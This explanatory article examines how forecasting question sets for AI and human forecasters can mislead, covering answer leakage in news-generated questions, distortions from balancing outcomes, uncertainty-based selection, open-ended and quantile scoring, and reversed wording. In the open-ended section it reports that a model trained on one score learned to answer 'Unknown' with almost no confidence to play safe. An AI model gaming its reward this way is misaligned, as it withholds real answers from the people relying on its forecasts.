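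Random errors in the answers have the opposite effect, because they penalize forecasters who are nearly certain. Paleka and colleagues calculate this for the log score, assuming true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a forecaster who knows every true chance scores best by keeping all forecasts between about 4% and about 96%.

### Paired questions from the news

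News articles can supply thousands of questions with known answers, but mostly about things that happened. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tried to correct for this by having a language model write two yes/no questions from each article, the first with the answer Yes and the second with the answer No. Their set, Daily Oracle, covers 2020 to 2024 and has 16,783 yes/no questions, about half with the answer Yes, and 14,727 questions with four options. In an earlier paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues also used a language model to write questions from news articles, and added slightly altered versions that resolve the opposite way. They instructed the model to leave out any hint that it was writing after the event.

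Paleka and colleagues checked whether the wording of the questions revealed the answers by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and testing it on later ones. The model had no news articles, so it could have had almost no information about most of the events.

| Questions | Accuracy by chance | DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes/no | 50% | over 80% |
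| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% |
| Remake of Daily Oracle with a newer model, four options | 25% | 55% |
| Manifold, yes/no | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus, yes/no | 50% | 55% |

The problem seems to be that the questions are far too specific. One is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this before the body turned up. A sensible forecaster would have put the chance close to zero, but the answer is Yes. Anyone who knows that the questions come from news articles can guess from the detail that the event happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in the set are like this, though they call this a subjective judgement.

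Adding a No question for each Yes question doesn't fix this, because the model writing the No question has to invent a false detail, and invented details may follow a pattern. One of Daily Oracle's No questions asks whether the main witness in a New York trial would be "someone other than Michael Cohen". Few people would phrase a question like that unless the witness was Cohen. Paleka and colleagues don't identify which words DeBERTa relied on, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

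Pairing questions can therefore balance the share of Yes answers while rewarding something other than forecasting. A forecaster who always predicts no change does terribly on Daily Oracle, but so does a careful one who gives unlikely events low probabilities. The effect on rankings depends on whether some models exploit the wording more than others, which nobody has measured. This problem affects Dai and colleagues' main finding less. Models' accuracy on the yes/no questions fell by an average of about 22% between 2020 and 2024, and a shortcut that worked equally well throughout wouldn't cause a decline.

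News articles also leave out some changes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. Before it closed, "What will its third-quarter revenue be?" was a reasonable question, and the answer turned out to be zero. But few journalists write about the revenue of a company that no longer exists, so a model working from news articles is unlikely to generate that question.

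### Why an even split by outcome misleads

Organisers could instead take real questions and randomly discard ones that resolved No until half of the remaining set is Yes. If 200 of 1,000 questions resolved Yes, they would keep all 200 and a random quarter of the other 800. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster had given a 20% chance to 100 of the original questions, and 20 of those resolved Yes. All 20 stay in the set, but only about 20 of the other 80 do, so events that the forecaster correctly gave a 20% chance now happen about half the time in the set.

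The same thing happens at every probability. If the base rate is b, an even split requires keeping a share b/(1 − b) of the No answers. Among questions with a true chance p, the odds of Yes start at p/(1 − p). Removing No answers raises these odds to

p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/b

With a base rate of 20%, the second factor is 0.8/0.2, so balancing multiplies the odds by four.

| True chance | Share resolving Yes after balancing |
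|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 94% |

Balancing can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions have a 10% chance of Yes and 200 have a 60% chance, which again gives 200 Yes answers on average. An honest forecaster says 10% and 60%, while an alarmist says 31% and 86%.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 1,000 questions | Brier score, 400 balanced questions |
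|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.120 | 0.233 |
| Alarmist | 0.168 | 0.181 |

The alarmist wins on the balanced set only because the organisers removed 600 questions on which nothing happened. A forecaster who knew about the balancing could also win by quadrupling all the odds, without knowing anything more about the events being forecast.

Balancing is harmless if the organisers undo it when scoring. In this example, they could count each remaining No four times, which on average gives the same scores as the full set. This would save money if each forecast were expensive, but the results would be noisier.

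### Choosing questions by what was known beforehand

Organisers can avoid this distortion by choosing questions based only on features known before the outcome. For example, they could keep every question with a market price between 10% and 90% on the day before forecasts are due. If 100 questions are priced at 20% and the price is accurate, all 100 stay in, about 20 resolve Yes, and 20% is still the best forecast. The set will have fewer near-certain questions, but it may not split evenly between Yes and No, since more prices may be near 20% than near 80%.

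The tournament that produced the superforecasters used a similar rule. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran it from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts reports that the organisers chose questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, the intelligence community picked the questions, which also covered oil prices and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe.

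Even with this rule, the status quo held on 120 of the 157 sampled tournament questions that Bo and colleagues classified. Like FutureSearch's 29% Yes share, this suggests that screening for uncertainty removes the most obvious questions but leaves a set in which the status quo still usually holds.

The tournament's rankings were quite stable, however. AI Impacts reports that the Good Judgment Project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters each year, and that about 70% of them kept that status the following year. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. Luck can't easily explain this stability, but a lasting habit of expecting little change could explain some of it. So could the project's decision to put superforecasters together in teams, which made them more accurate.

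Choosing questions by prior uncertainty can also narrow the range of true chances, which leaves little room for any forecaster to stand out. A forecaster who knew every true chance would score about a fifth better than one who always said 50% if the chances were spread evenly between 10% and 90%, as in the earlier example, but only about 5% better if they were spread between 30% and 70%. It then takes a very large set to tell real differences in skill from luck.

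The method also assumes that market prices correctly identify which questions are uncertain. Traders in Kalshi's single-name markets overpay for Yes, so a set of mid-priced questions from those markets would look uncertain but still favour a bot that always bet on No.

Researchers often drop questions that few people have forecast, to exclude Manifold questions such as whether the question's author will lift weights today. Paleka and colleagues found that this filter also removes many reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve too quickly to attract many forecasters.

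The rule's most serious drawback is that it excludes the biggest surprises. Of 1,000 events that the market accurately prices at 3%, about 30 will happen. A set limited to prices between 10% and 90% includes none of them, so it can't be used to test whether a forecaster would have anticipated any of them.

### Open-ended questions

Another option is to ask questions that can't be answered with Yes or No, although mixed sets still rely heavily on yes/no questions. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of AI forecasters' reasoning, has 345 questions, of which 69% are yes/no, 13% are multiple choice, 12% ask for a quantity and 6% ask when something will happen.

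In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions with free-form answers, such as who would become Ukraine's new prime minister. They argue that yes/no questions are poor training material because a model that reasons badly still has a good chance of being right. A lucky guess is much less likely on an open-ended question.

Chandak and colleagues had a model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, then cut them down to 52,183. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, mostly because the article didn't clearly support the answer. More than 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer in their own text, so it rewrote or removed them. Chandak and colleagues also dropped every question with a numeric answer.

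For each question, the forecaster gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. The score is

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if it is wrong

Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gives a probability of zero scores zero whatever the answer. Forecasters can't default to "No" on these questions, but they can still play safe by giving a probability near zero. If an answer has a chance p of being right, an honest forecaster's expected score is p², so a guess with a 5% chance scores only 0.0025 on average. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. They then added one point for each correct answer, which raised the expected score of the same 5% guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

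A harder problem to fix is that forecasters can often infer from the question that something will change. Asking who will be confirmed as the new prime minister by 17 July implies that someone will be. Parliament had already scheduled that vote, so the question revealed little. But Chandak and colleagues also give the example of asking which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. Beforehand, it might have been harder to predict whether the government would buy such a stake at all. The organisers could accept "none" as an answer, but then a forecaster who always predicts no change would again have a default answer.

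Tests by OpenForecaster8B's developers suggest that question format can affect how models rank. Their small model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, but GPT-OSS-120B did better on 449 binary Metaculus questions from May to November. Format isn't the only possible reason, since the topics also differed and OpenForecaster8B had trained on 52,000 open-ended questions but only about 2,000 binary ones.

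A separate experiment supports the idea that open-ended and binary questions require partly different skills. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of the same model on 20,000 questions of one kind or the other. Training on open-ended questions raised the model's open-ended score from −0.009 to 0.086 but didn't help on Metaculus's binary questions. Training on binary questions improved its binary forecasts but raised its open-ended score only to 0.004.

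### Numbers and reversed wording

Numeric questions can't be answered "No", but a forecaster who expects no change can still give today's value. If a central bank changes its interest rate at one meeting in four, someone who always names the current rate will be exactly right three times out of four.

Asking for quantiles makes predicting the status quo less effective, because forecasters also have to estimate how far the value might move. Quantile forecasts are often scored with the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, which the outcome should fall below nine times in ten, the forecaster loses 0.9 points for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below. Other quantiles work the same way with different weights.

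| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names today's value throughout | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Adds the usual range of movement | 90 | 100 | 110 | 7 |

The second forecaster can't predict which way the price will go, but cuts the loss by more than half by knowing how much it usually moves. A fair baseline for quantile questions is therefore today's value plus the historical range of changes. Beating a forecaster who gives today's value for every quantile is little evidence of skill.

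Reversing the wording of half the questions evens out the Yes and No answers. This keeps forecasters from scoring well by giving every question the same probability, but they can still do so by always predicting no change. The rewording doesn't affect the score of anyone whose forecasts are consistent, because 10% on "Will the minister resign?" and 90% on "Will the minister stay?" have the same squared error.

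Asking the same forecaster a question and its negation, then averaging the two forecasts, cancels any lean towards the outcome that the question names. If an AI model gives a 15% chance that a minister will resign and a 95% chance that the minister will stay, the second answer implies a 5% chance of resigning, so the average is 10%. The drawback is that both versions depend on the same event, so the organisers need two forecasts for each result.

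Training a model to forecast doesn't necessarily make its answers to a question and its opposite more consistent. Chandak and colleagues ran OpenForecaster8B through ten tests from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. It did better than the untrained model overall, but on the test that compares these two answers, its inconsistency was 46% higher on one measure and 37% higher on another.

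### The case for a natural mix

All these methods either include fewer questions where the status quo holds or give those questions less weight, but people who use forecasts also need to know when nothing will change. A government that prepares for every possible crisis wastes money and may start ignoring warnings.

A balanced question set understates how many of a system's warnings will be false when crises are rare. Suppose a warning system catches 80% of crises and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet cases. On a set of 30 crises and 30 quiet cases, it gives 24 correct warnings and three false ones, so one warning in nine is false. If crises occur in only 3% of cases, a set of 1,000 has 30 crises and 970 quiet cases. The system then gives 24 correct warnings and 97 false ones, so about four warnings in five are false.

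Small probabilities can matter for decisions. If preparing for a crisis costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the crisis is above 5%. A forecaster who can tell a 2% risk from an 8% risk is useful for this decision, but a question set limited to chances between 10% and 90% can't test that ability.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes superforecasters as better than others at achieving hits "at an acceptable cost in false alarms". He says that how much to reward confidence depends on the decision. The writer Nassim Taleb is sceptical about forecasting rare disasters and prefers to make systems robust to them. Tetlock replies that nobody can afford a contingency plan for everything, and that choosing which to make requires probabilities.

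Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch want a question set whose forecasts don't cluster near 0% or 100%, but they also want good performance on the set to indicate good performance on real forecasting tasks. A set can't fully meet both aims if most of the risks that a client monitors never happen.

A question set can keep a natural mix without copying a platform's questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that Polymarket has a disproportionate number of questions about sport and cryptocurrency prices, while Manifold has many about its users' personal lives. To get a natural mix, a foreign ministry might ask the same questions each month about every risk on its watch list, whether or not the risk is in the news. Most would resolve No, so the ministry would need years of results to judge how well its forecasters anticipate change.
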